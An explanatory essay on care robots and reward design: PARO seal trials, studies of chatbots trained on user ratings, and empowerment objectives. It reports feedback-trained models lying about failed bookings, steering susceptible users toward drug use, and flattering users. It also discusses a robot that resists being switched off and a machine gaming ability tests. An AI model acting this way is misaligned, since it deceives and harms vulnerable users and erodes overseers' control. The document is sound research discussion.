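We can't use these cases to estimate how often a machine would fail, because they are all cases in which carers failed, and they leave out the many nurses who sat with a frightened resident until she was calm. Even in the homes that inspectors criticized, some staff objected. One administrator said they had thought the practice was wrong when they first heard of it, because they knew the residents did not have schizophrenia. Company officials overruled the staff who objected, but some of those staff later talked to inspectors. A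 company that ran a thousand homes with copies of one machine would have nobody on the night shift to object or talk to inspectors unless it also kept some people there.

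## Trials of care robots and of chat systems trained on approval

Some nursing homes already use robots to comfort residents with dementia. The most studied is PARO, a furry robotic baby seal that weighs about two and a half kilograms. It blinks, moves its flippers, makes seal noises, and acts more affectionate towards people who stroke it and speak kindly to it. It can't fetch a drink or call a nurse, so it is a carer only in a very limited sense. But because it soothes people and does little else, trials of PARO are a good way to test whether soothing people also does them good.

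### A seal, a switched-off seal and usual care

*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes the largest trial of PARO at the time, with 415 residents of 28 Australian care homes. The researchers randomly assigned whole homes because residents of the same home might have shared the seal. Nine homes got PARO, ten got a PARO with its robotic features disabled, and nine continued their usual care. Three afternoons a week for ten weeks, an assistant gave each resident in the first two groups the seal, left them alone with it for 15 minutes, and then collected it.

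Comparing the working seal with the disabled one shows how much of the effect comes from holding something soft. Residents looked at the working seal more (by 0.61 of a standard deviation) and talked to it slightly more (0.29). But coders watching videos of the sessions found no clear difference between the two seals in residents' pleasure or agitation. Compared with usual care, the working seal increased pleasure by 0.20 of a standard deviation and reduced agitation by 0.12, both small effects. Moyle and colleagues concluded that a care home short of money could use a soft toy instead.

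All of these outcomes are signals measured over a short time. The coders compared the fifteen minutes with the seal to the fifteen minutes before. Care staff also rated each resident's agitation over the previous two weeks, and those ratings did not differ between the groups. Staff often left the forms incomplete, so the trial may have missed a real improvement. It is also quite possible that residents were calmer during their 45 minutes a week with the seal but no calmer the rest of the time.

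The working seal's advantage over usual care in residents' pleasure also shrank, from 0.78 of a standard deviation in the first week to 0.60 in the fifth and 0.35 in the tenth. Five weeks after the sessions ended, the researchers could no longer detect it. An engineer who judged the seal by residents' pleasure in the first week would think it more than twice as effective as it was by the tenth. A few residents also became angry, sometimes because the seal had interrupted them and sometimes because the assistant took it away.

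Some residents wore armbands that recorded their movements. The review *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* reports a greater reduction in steps by day and by night, and in daytime physical activity. The armband data don't show whether this change was good for a resident, because walking less could mean that she has stopped pacing the corridor in distress or that she is losing the strength to walk.

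In *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia*, Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) combined the armband results with those of a second trial. Residents who had the robot spent about half an hour less lying down during the day. The combined data showed no significant change in steps, physical activity, time awake or time lying down at night. This is some evidence that the seal did not simply make people drowsy, but it does not show that they slept or functioned better.

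### What the reviews add up to

Fan and colleagues reviewed 15 publications on robots for people with dementia. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026) covered 34 publications with 2,476 participants, including children with autism and children in hospital. The table gives their combined results in standard deviations, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. Positive numbers mean better results with the robot.

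| Outcome | Fan and colleagues | Kim and Jeon |
|---|---|---|
| Agitation | 0.36 (0.17 to 0.56) | 0.32 (−0.07 to 0.71) |
| Neuropsychiatric symptoms | 0.09 (−0.16 to 0.35) | 0.44 (0.03 to 0.84) |
| Depression | 0.20 (−0.15 to 0.54) | 0.20 (−0.08 to 0.49) |
| Cognitive function | 0.09 (−0.09 to 0.26) | 0.18 (−0.62 to 0.98) |
| Quality of life | 0.05 (−0.30 to 0.41) | 0.15 (−0.41 to 0.71) |

The reviews' estimates for agitation are nearly the same, although only the first found a statistically significant effect. Kim and Jeon used a more cautious method, which gives wide intervals when there are only four trials to combine, and their four were not the same as Fan's. Their one significant result, for neuropsychiatric symptoms (a group that includes agitation, anxiety and delusions), loses significance if they leave out any one of five of the six trials behind it. They rated no trial as having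 a low risk of bias, partly because residents and nurses know when there is a robot in the room.

Both reviews estimate a larger effect on agitation than on quality of life. This would be expected if the robots improved signs of wellbeing more than wellbeing itself, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance. Quality of life is also hard to measure in people who can no longer describe it. Several trials used the Quality of Life in Late-Stage Dementia scale, on which a carer rates how often the resident smiles, cries or looks uncomfortable, so this measure also consists largely of signs.

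Results vary between trials. *Systematic review of the efficacy of pharmacological and non-pharmacological interventions* found seven robot studies that measured quality of life. Two reported a significant improvement, and another reported a significant decline among residents who had PARO. The most encouraging result in Kim and Jeon's review comes from a four-month trial of Joy for All cats and dogs, which are much cheaper than PARO. Neuropsychiatric symptoms improved by about one standard deviation, but the trial analysed only 63 residents, and small trials often produce inflated estimates.

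Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026) measured staff burden as well as residents' symptoms in *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement*. The month-long trial included 85 residents of group homes in Japan. Staff put the PARO seals on a table in the common room for an hour, either once or three times a week, and otherwise had little involvement. Staff-reported burden fell by 3.3 points more with three sessions a week than with one (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 6.3). Residents' symptoms fell by 2.0 points more, but that difference was not significant (−0.1 to 4.1).

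The trial does not show that the seal helped only the staff. Both scores moved in the same direction, and the pandemic ended the trial before it had enough participants. Less exhausted carers may also treat residents more kindly. However, the same care workers supplied both scores, presumably knowing how often the seal came, and no group went without it. One of the researchers also works at the institute that developed PARO. The trial still shows why engineers should record carers' relief and residents' wellbeing separately.

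### Fewer drugs

The most interesting claim for PARO, a robotic seal, is that it can replace some medication. If holding it calms a resident with dementia, staff may not take the shortcut of sedating her, and she would avoid the risks that antipsychotics carry for people with dementia.

In a 2017 American trial of 61 residents, Petersen and colleagues found that those who had PARO needed fewer psychotropic drugs and painkillers. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* includes an earlier analysis of 14 studies by Ong and colleagues, which found that medication use fell by half a standard deviation (p = 0.02) but quality of life hardly changed. The evidence is thin, though. Kim and Jeon noticed that Petersen's published table and abstract seem to show depression scores moving in opposite directions, which is a reason for caution about the trial's other results.

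Staff decide whether to give a drug partly by looking at the resident's face, so drug use also depends on outward signs, though it seems a more solid outcome than a smile. *The use of technology by seniors with neurocognitive disorders in long-term care* describes a pilot trial by Pu and colleagues with 43 residents who had dementia and chronic pain. Residents who had PARO received less as-needed medication, and their pain improved on an observational measure. Their regular medication and the staff's own ratings of their pain did not change.

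The seal may have relieved their pain, as distraction and company can, or it may have relieved only the signs of pain. A woman whose hip hurts may stop moaning while she strokes a seal, and a nurse who hears no moaning may not bring her a painkiller. The robot would then have left her worse off, although the record would show less medication and a calmer resident. To tell which happened, researchers would have to examine her hip or check whether she moved more easily afterwards. The ambiguity matters less for sedatives, because a resident benefits from avoiding an unnecessary antipsychotic even if the seal has done nothing about the cause of her distress.

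PARO may also be least useful for the residents staff are most likely to sedate, those who shout and hit out. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes a study in which residents who were less agitated at the start gained more from the robotic seal. The researchers recommended it only for people with low or moderate agitation.

### Comfort by illusion

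Robert and Linda Sparrow would object to care robots even if every trial had succeeded. In *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006), they argue that robots cannot meet old people's emotional and social needs, because a robot has no feelings about anyone. An old woman who feels loved by a robot is mistaken, and on their view happiness that depends on this mistake does her no good. They also think it is disrespectful to offer her the appearance of care in place of care.

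This is Nozick's objection to the experience machine, applied to a robot seal that nursing homes can buy. A hedonist would reject the objection because the woman's pleasure is real. The objection is stronger on Darwall's account of welfare, because the seal cannot want anything for her sake.

But the objection applies only to residents who are deceived. Many people know that PARO is a machine and enjoy it as they would a doll. Moyle's residents seem to have enjoyed a switched-off seal about as much as a working one, so their pleasure may have depended little on believing it was alive. Few people would say that Winnicott wronged the boy by leaving him his blanket. The case is harder when someone with severe dementia believes that the seal is alive and worries about whether it has eaten. Correcting her might upset her, and she might soon forget the correction. It seems reasonable to let her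 enjoy the seal, provided that staff don't tell her it is hungry to get her to eat.

The Sparrows' other main argument is that robots will reduce human contact. They expect homes to use robots to save on staff, depriving residents of human company they badly need. Moyle's trial could not test this prediction, because every home continued its ordinary care and added the seal to it. Kim and Jeon cite a projected worldwide shortage of nearly 13 million health workers by 2035, so the temptation to replace staff with robots will be strong. Moyle and colleagues say that PARO should not replace staff time, and suggest using it when staff are unavoidably busy. However, managers may be quicker to decide that staff are unavoidably busy when a seal is available.

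*Quantitative Research on Digitalized Treatment Options for Older Adults With Mental Illness* mentions the worry that social robots treat patients like infants or dehumanize dementia care, and adds that very few of the studies it covered discussed ethics.

### Training on the thumbs-up

PARO adapts a little to whoever strokes it, but nobody has trained it intensively to win approval. Companies can train large language models, the programs behind chatbots, in this way because millions of users can rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings cost companies nothing, and a chatbot that people like is good for business.

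In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what such training might do. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely. It talked to other language models, which played the users and rated its answers. The researchers picked out the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, adjusted the model to make the good kind more likely and the bad kind less likely, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

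They tried four kinds of conversation. In the first, a user treated the chatbot as a therapist and told it he was tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence. In the second, a user asked it to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that only the chatbot could see. In the third, a user asked whether to try something risky for the first time, and in the fourth, a user asked about politics.

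Before training, the model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. After a few rounds, it learned to encourage drug use when users wanted it to, and to tell users that their tickets were booked when they were not. It left out the dangers of risky choices and agreed with political opinions, however extreme. The false booking resembles a machine carer telling parents every evening that their daughter has had a lovely day, because in both cases people approve only because they can't see what happened.

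At first the researchers assumed that every user would reward bad answers, which is unrealistic for therapy because many people are grateful for honest advice. They therefore made most simulated users independent and a few gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and described these traits in the background they gave the model. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to give the others sensible advice.

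An invented example shows why training can favour a chatbot that gives harmful encouragement only to susceptible users. Suppose these users make up 2 per cent of the total and rate good advice 3 out of 10 and harmful encouragement 9, while independent users rate them 8 and 2. A chatbot that gives everybody good advice averages 7.90, and one that gives everybody harmful encouragement averages 2.14. One that gives good advice to independent users and harmful encouragement to susceptible users averages 8.02, so training favours it. A company might not notice, because the average is only 0.12 higher than when everybody gets good advice, and 98 users in 100 would truthfully report that the chatbot had given them good advice.

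The household machine uses a sedative to change the grandfather until he approves, whereas the chatbot in the therapy conversations found people who would already approve. Both approaches are similarly bad for the people least able to protect themselves. A household machine that behaved like the chatbot might look after the parents impeccably, because they ask questions, and treat the grandfather worse.

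### Repairs that failed

One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, they did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. They did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a company that relied on those tests would have been falsely reassured. Even without this remedy, tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no change after training on user ratings.

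The other remedy was to have a second language model examine each conversation and remove the harmful ones from the training data. This helped in some cases. In the ticket-booking case, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking but learned to talk users out of booking, such as by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. The user still didn't find out about the error, and the second model was less likely to flag the conversation as harmful.

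The researchers also let the trained model write out its reasoning privately before it answered. It almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, sometimes misreading the facts it had been given. An inspector who read such notes from the household machine might find repeated expressions of concern for the grandfather. Williams and colleagues point out that models' written reasoning does not reliably reveal how they reach their answers, so the notes do not prove that the model intended to manipulate anyone. They do show that when a machine expresses concern for someone in its reasoning, this is weak evidence that it treats that person well.

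Because the users were simulated, this experiment can only show that the failure is possible. The researchers call the set-up for the conversations about risky choices unrealistic, because the harmful choice always turned out pleasantly. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm. The same result appeared with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, but all the models tested are small and old by current standards.

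For evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues cite a study from about the same time by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to convince people that wrong answers to factual and coding questions were right. Those people were evaluating answers, not seeking care. Williams and colleagues expect users to be easier to exploit than hired evaluators, because a chatbot has much more information about a user who confides in it.

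### The update OpenAI withdrew

A few months later, something similar happened in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time. Users soon posted examples of the model praising terrible ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and published two explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*.

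According to the second of these, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Besides flattering users, the model had begun to validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions.

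The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update because of the favourable results. It later called this the wrong decision.

This is stronger evidence than the simulation in that the users were real and the company had no wish to demonstrate a failure. But it is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment that separated their effects. We have only the company's own judgement that the ratings contributed. The failure was easy to see because the model flattered almost everybody. If it had flattered only the most susceptible 2 per cent of users, complaints might have taken much longer than three days to appear.

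### What people liked and what it did to them

Researchers did not measure what happened to the users in either case. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) argues that they need to find out, because people's preferences change as they talk to a machine over weeks and months. Someone who talks every day to a companion that never tires or takes offence may come to prefer it to their friends. The paper cites studies in which chatbot companions eased people's loneliness and others in which people became unhealthily dependent on them.

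*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week randomized study of 981 people. The researchers assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

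The assigned conditions made fairly small differences. People who spoke to the chatbot initially seemed less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who had open-ended ones. The clearest pattern was that people who chose to use the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, and spent less time with others.

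That pattern does not show that chatbots cause loneliness. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot but not the amount of use, so people who were already lonely may have chatted more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether participants would have been better off without one. The pattern does show why a company should not treat hours of use as a sign of wellbeing, since the grandfather who talks to his machine for four hours a day may love its company or may have nobody else.

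Experiments on flattering advice come closer to a direct test, because researchers can decide which participants are flattered. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not.

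People who got the flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A machine trained on their ratings would therefore learn to give flattering answers, even though these made people less willing to repair the relationship.

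Suppose the grandfather's friends stopped calling because he insulted one of them at cards. If a machine told him he had been right, he would give it a thumbs-up, but he would be less likely to call them. Without drugging him, the machine would have removed some of the discomfort that might have sent him back to his friends.

The experiments measured only what people said they were willing to do, not whether they apologized, and did not follow them for months. Taking someone's side is also sometimes right, since a woman whose brother has stolen from her does not owe him an apology. But because people were assigned at random, differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the result. Of the studies here, these experiments are the clearest case of a treatment that raised people's ratings while making something that matters to them worse.

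*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) describes training on people's preferences as neutral in itself. But the preferences companies collect may have little to do with how well people's lives go. If Cheng's participants had rated the advice a year later, after losing or keeping the friend, their ratings might have trained a better adviser. Those ratings would be slow and expensive to collect, though, and by then the adviser might have persuaded some participants not to miss a friend they had lost.

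### A test with a medicine cabinet

None of these studies tested a machine with a caregiving drive, and none showed a machine choosing to sedate anyone. PARO has no goal for the person who holds it. Williams's chatbots could only talk, and they were rewarded for approval, not for making anyone calm or relieved. The closest they came to sedation was encouraging users to take drugs they already wanted.

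Researchers could test the household case without risk by simulating it. They would give a model a crying infant or an anxious old man whose distress had a hidden cause, and let it choose between investigating, distracting and sedating. They would reward one copy for minutes of quiet, another for the family's ratings, and a third for the simulated person's health some weeks later. They would then vary how long the proper treatment took, and record the length at which each copy began to choose sedation. They should also include a few families who never ask questions, because Williams's results suggest that a machine might misbehave only with them.

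## Attempts to make a person's growth the objective

Researchers could add a fourth copy of the machine to that simulation and reward it for how much the person is able to do. Sedatives limit what people can do, so this reward would seem to discourage the copy from sedating the person. The idea suits the philosophers who think care should aim at agency, and it resembles how parents withdraw help as a child learns to do things alone. Engineers need a number for how much someone can do, and information theory, the mathematics of communication, provides one called *empowerment*.

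### Counting what a person can bring about

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005 as a general way to describe how much control an agent has over its surroundings. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, used it to train machines that assist people. The empowerment of a person in situation *s* is

E(*s*) = max I(*A*; *S* | *s*), where I(*A*; *S* | *s*) = H(*S* | *s*) − H(*S* | *A*, *s*).

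Here *A* is the sequence of actions the person takes over a fixed period, *S* is the situation at the end of it, and H is uncertainty measured in bits. I is the *mutual information* between *A* and *S*. Suppose an observer guesses at noon how things will stand in the evening. The mutual information is the amount by which her uncertainty shrinks if she learns everything the grandfather did in between. The maximum is over all the ways he might choose his actions, so empowerment depends on what he could do, whether or not he does it.

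Suppose that one afternoon he can choose whether to telephone a friend, walk to the shop and rock the baby. These choices give him 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 distinct outcomes. If he can bring about each one reliably, his empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. After the tranquillizer he dozes in his chair whatever he had meant to do, which leaves one outcome and log₂ 1 = 0 bits. A machine rewarded for his empowerment therefore loses 3 bits by sedating him, and it can measure this loss without looking at his face.

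Unreliable choices count for less, so a yes-or-no choice that comes out the wrong way one time in ten is worth about 0.53 bits instead of 1. Variety that he does not control does not add to his empowerment. If nurses drew lots each day to decide which of eight rooms he sat in, learning what he did would not reduce the observer's uncertainty about the room, and his empowerment would be zero.

The measure also rises as the girl grows. At five months she can grasp a rattle or drop it, and once she crawls she can reach every corner of the room. A healthy, alert child can therefore get the highest score, which is impossible when the reward counts quiet minutes. A chance to practise crawling adds a great deal to what she can bring about over the next year but almost nothing over the next ten minutes, so the length of the period matters a lot. Researchers have to approximate the figure for a year,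 because someone who chooses among ten actions just twenty times already has 10²⁰ possible sequences.

### The servant machine

In an example from Du and colleagues, heavy objects block a man's way down a hallway. A robot could move the objects or carry him. They argue that a robot rewarded for his empowerment clears the path so that he can get there on his own. But the formula does not guarantee this. If the robot carries him wherever he asks, his spoken requests are actions too, and they bring about at least as many outcomes as walking would. He may even score higher, since the robot can take him upstairs. After two years of being carried, he may hardly be able to walk, yet his empowerment will not have fallen as long as the robot keeps working.

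Engineers could detect this by measuring what a person can do with the machine and without it, and tracking the second figure over time. The table gives invented numbers, in bits, for two machines that might look after the grandfather. The servant does everything he asks, while the helper does only what he can't do for himself.

| Time | With the servant | Without the servant | With the helper | Without the helper |
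|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| After one year | 6 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| After two years | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

A machine rewarded for the figure measured with itself present will become a servant, because that scores 6 bits instead of 4. Only the figures measured without the machine show that the number of outcomes he can bring about alone has fallen from eight to two. But engineers should not reward the unaided figure alone, since the machine would then have no reason to bring him a glass of water that he will never again be able to fetch himself. The girl's unaided figure should rise, but it will rise somewhat whatever the machine does, because infants mature, so she should be compared with similar children. Nobody can leave a five-month-old alone for the test, so an adult would have to sit in the room without helping while she tries to reach a toy.

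### Blocks, spacecraft and onions

Du and colleagues first tested their idea in a simple simulated grid. A simulated person was trying to reach a certain square, but blocks too heavy for her to move hemmed her in. An assistant could move the blocks but did not know which square she wanted. One version of the assistant tried to infer her goal from her movements, and another simply increased her empowerment.

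In one set of trials, four blocks surrounded the person in the middle of the grid. When the assistant inferred her goal from two candidates, one of them correct, she succeeded in every trial and needed 2.6 steps on average. She succeeded in only 55 per cent of trials if the correct goal was missing from the list, and in 50 per cent if the assistant considered every square a possible goal. The assistant sometimes put a block on the square she wanted. She then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further clue, and both stayed there until time ran out. With empowerment as the reward, she succeeded in every trial but took 4.8 steps. Inference is therefore better when a machine has a short and accurate list of what someone might want, and empowerment is safer when it does not.

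They then asked 20 people to play a video game, landing a spacecraft with the help of an automatic copilot that could not see the landing site. Each person flew 50 times with a copilot rewarded only for successful landings and 50 times with one that also got a small bonus for empowerment. People landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with the other (p < 0.0001). The copilot trained with the bonus had learned to steady the craft, which made it easier to steer. True empowerment takes too long to compute during a game, so the researchers instead simulated ten random flights from each position and measured how widely the endpoints spread. Chance disturbances that the pilot doesn't control can also widen the spread, so this substitute is reliable only if they are about equally strong everywhere.

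Myers, Ellis and colleagues developed a version that works in more complicated settings in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). They compare their assistant to a good parent, who prepares a child to make important decisions instead of prescribing the best outcome. One neural network learns to predict the future from the present situation and the person's latest action, and another learns to predict it from the situation alone. The assistant earns reward when including the action improves the prediction.

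They tested it in Overcooked, a game in which cooks share a kitchen, with a simulated partner trained to imitate human players. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 points with this method, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random, 39 when it tried to infer its partner's reward, and 5 with Du and colleagues' method. In another kitchen, the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one too, although another pot was nearly full. No real person took part, so the experiment shows only that the method can be trained and that it helps a partner who behaves like the simulated one.

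Myers and colleagues call their measure *effective empowerment* because it leaves out the maximum and uses the actions the person tends to take. This makes the measure much easier to estimate, but it changes what the machine is rewarded for. A man who always spends his afternoon the same way has an effective empowerment of zero, however many other things he could do, because an observer who already expects his action learns nothing from seeing it. The machine could earn more reward by unsettling his habits, even if he liked them.

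They also proved that if the assistant looks far enough ahead, high effective empowerment guarantees the person a certain average success in reaching his goals. The proof assumes that his possible goals are spread evenly over every situation that could arise. Real goals are not spread this way, since hardly anyone wants to fall and break a hip, for example.

### An assistant that stops at the decision

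Language models that suggest a programmer's next few lines of code often begin well, then solve a problem the programmer does not have. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, reasoned that when a programmer types something predictable, her typing does little to determine how the program will turn out. An assistant could write those parts and leave the real decisions to her.

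To train such an assistant, the researchers cut off existing programs at random points and had a language model estimate how probable the remaining code was. They kept the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold, and trained the assistant to write that much and stop. The method needs no human ratings, so it avoids the thumbs-up feedback that led chatbots to flatter users.

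In a double-blind study, 18 programmers worked on a problem alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant had the new training. The other was the untrained model, with its suggestions cut off after 20 words or parts of words. Seventy-eight per cent of the programmers said they would rather use the trained assistant (p = 0.015). They accepted 8.08 per cent of its suggestions and 6.18 per cent of the other's, and deleted less of what they had accepted from it. The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333, and they were about half as long. By these averages, each programmer accepted about 17 suggestions from the trained assistant and 21 from the other. People may therefore have preferred it mainly because it interrupted them less, which is a real benefit, but a smaller one than being better able to write programs.

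The session ended with the second assistant and a questionnaire, so the study cannot show whether the programmers could write better code alone afterwards. The method may not help learners. An expert finds it tedious to type lines she can predict, but a beginner may need to type them many times. A girl who has just learned to pull herself up on a chair does it over and over, and a machine that finished every predictable action would lift her each time she reached for the chair. It would also take over making the grandfather's tea, which he does the same way every day and which may be one of the last things he can do without help.

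### Goals instead of outcomes

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham think empowerment is the wrong measure of power because it counts the situations a person can bring about, whether or not they satisfy any goal. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) therefore starts from a list of goals a person might have. For each goal, Heitzig and Potham estimate the chance that he would attain it if he tried, given his mistakes and what he expects other people to do. They square these chances, add them up and take the logarithm to base 2, so eight goals he is sure to attain give 3 bits. Squaring favours reliable choices, so two goals he is sure to attain give log₂ 2 = 1 bit, while four goals that each have a 50% chance of success give log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0.

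Researchers tested a robot with this kind of reward in a small simulated world, where a locked door stood between a person and his goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, even though it had no information about what his goal was.

Because the measure accounts for a person's mistakes, more options are not always better. Heitzig and Potham (2026) calculate in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that the best number of options is roughly e^β − 1, where β describes how reliably the person picks the one he wants. If the grandfather's β is 2, the robot should offer him six options. If his memory fails and β drops to 1, it should offer him two. This suits him much better than ordinary empowerment, which would have a machine keep adding buttons to his remote control.

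Heitzig and Potham also suggest a remedy for the servant problem. Engineers could force the robot to assume a small probability that, at any time, it will begin to act at random or even against people. It would then have a reason to prepare people to manage without it. The probability needed depends on the case. In the two-year row of the table above, a robot that simply averaged its figures would prefer being a helper only if it expected to be out of action more than half the time. Heitzig and Potham's formulas give extra weight to bad outcomes, so a smaller probability might be enough. Their view that the robot would teach people useful skills is only an intuition, with no experiment to support it.

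Without this remedy, dependence makes the machine harder to switch off. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis, the robot generally lets people pause it but prevents them from destroying it, because that would end its help for good. It may even disable the pause button if people have much more power with its help than without it. A servant machine creates that difference, so the weaker the grandfather gets, the more reason it has to refuse when his daughter tries to turn it off.

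### Options nobody wants, and choices that close others

If an engineer puts a panel of ten light switches beside the grandfather's chair, the grandfather can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of lights. That is 10 bits, compared with 3 for his friend, the shop and the baby. A machine that kept him in the chair with the panel would score higher on the formula than one that got him out of the house.

Replacing outcomes with goals does not automatically solve this. Heitzig and Potham require every possible situation to satisfy at least one goal on the list, and all goals to count equally. The designers could list the 1,024 patterns as separate goals, in which case the panel again scores highest, or treat them all as one goal, in which case the panel is nearly worthless. They have to choose by judging what matters in an old man's life, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. Heitzig and Potham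 mention a compromise in which the machine gradually learns which goals he has and gives them more weight. This would help, but a machine that had narrowed his wants to his chair, his television and his tea could then easily give him power over everything he wanted. Laukkonen and colleagues would let people decide for themselves what a machine should help them pursue, which works for a competent grandfather but not for an infant.

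People also have good reasons to give up options. Myers and colleagues point out that a couple who have a child can go to fewer places on holiday, and that nobody wants a machine to discourage them from having one. The spacecraft copilot showed the same fault on a small scale. When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, it overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft has more options in the air than on the ground. In the household, if the grandfather wanted to promise to look after the girl every Tuesday, a machine that guarded his options would try to talk him out of it.

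Heitzig and Potham have a partial answer. Being able to commit oneself is itself a power, so their robot has a reason to carry out a person's final decision. It also has a reason to delay, because the person keeps his other options until it acts. In one of their examples, the person gives the wrong order one time in ten, and the robot asks him to confirm once and then obeys. This is sensible for a single decision, such as selling a car, but it deals less well with promises, which a person has to keep renewing while the alternatives remain open.

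### One person's gain at another's cost

The parents bought the machine, so it might count only their empowerment. It could then store the pushchair in front of the grandfather's door because that leaves the parents the most room. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested how often something like this happens. They generated 400 small simulated worlds, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The assistant earned reward only for helping the user. In each world, they compared the bystander's empowerment over the next three moves with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table gives the percentage of worlds in which the bystander had less empowerment than with the random assistant.

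| What the assistant could do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for serving the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant harmed the bystander without aiming to. In one world, it stayed on the square the bystander was trying to reach. In another, a box had trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant left it there because freeing him did not help the user. An assistant that moved boxes at random would sometimes have freed him, so part of the loss in the table comes from neglect.

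Empowerment did better than goal inference when the assistant had the most power. Yang and colleagues think this is because the assistant treated the bystander's movements as random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so they did not upset its plans. An assistant serving a particular goal may have treated his movements as interference and frozen him. Even so, empowering one person left another worse off in more than a quarter of worlds.

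In a further test, the researchers rewarded the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Among 106 worlds where the original reward had hurt the bystander, his empowerment rose in 52 per cent and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. A plain sum also lets a large gain for one person outweigh a severe loss for another. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives more weight to whoever has least. With their original setting, if the grandfather goes from two options to one, no gain for one other person who starts with two options can outweigh his loss. Gains for two people can, however. If both parents also start with two options, his loss is outweighed once each of them has more than four. Engineers can strengthen the protection by changing one parameter, but somebody has to decide how many other people must gain before it is acceptable to leave him without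 a choice.

### A person who will not grow

Nothing could make the grandfather's wife more capable in the last week of her life. Suppose that while awake she could still choose whether to speak to a visitor and whether to sip water, which is 2 bits, and that under sedation she had no choices. Over seven days, the machine's total would be 14 bits if it kept her awake and 0 if it sedated her. Her agony would affect the total only if it stopped her from doing something.

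It is unclear whether Heitzig and Potham's robot would obey a woman who asked to be sedated until death. They expect it to obey confirmed requests, but also to withhold the means of self-harm from anyone likely to use them, and this sedation would end all her power. Even if the robot obeyed, it would do so because she had chosen sedation, and it would have no reason to suggest sedation to a woman too exhausted to ask.

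In Du and colleagues' formula, empowerment is a bonus added to another reward, which could include relief from pain. Engineers would then have to set the bonus's weight, and the spacecraft hovered when that weight was too high.

If the grandfather has dementia, his unaided figure will also fall, though gradually, even with the best possible care. An engineer who judged machines by the raw change in this figure would rank one that looked after healthy toddlers far above one that looked after him. She would have to compare him with people in a similar condition and give a machine credit for slowing his decline, even though he got worse.

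### Ability as a signal

Engineers have to infer a person's abilities from tests, much as they infer comfort from smiles, so a machine rewarded for ability may learn to produce good test results instead. Suppose a visitor checks once a month how many of twenty tasks the girl can do unaided. The machine could drill her every day on those tasks, such as stacking a particular set of cups. She would score better than a girl who had spent the month playing, but she might have learned much less. The machine could also give the grandfather a stimulant on the morning of his test.

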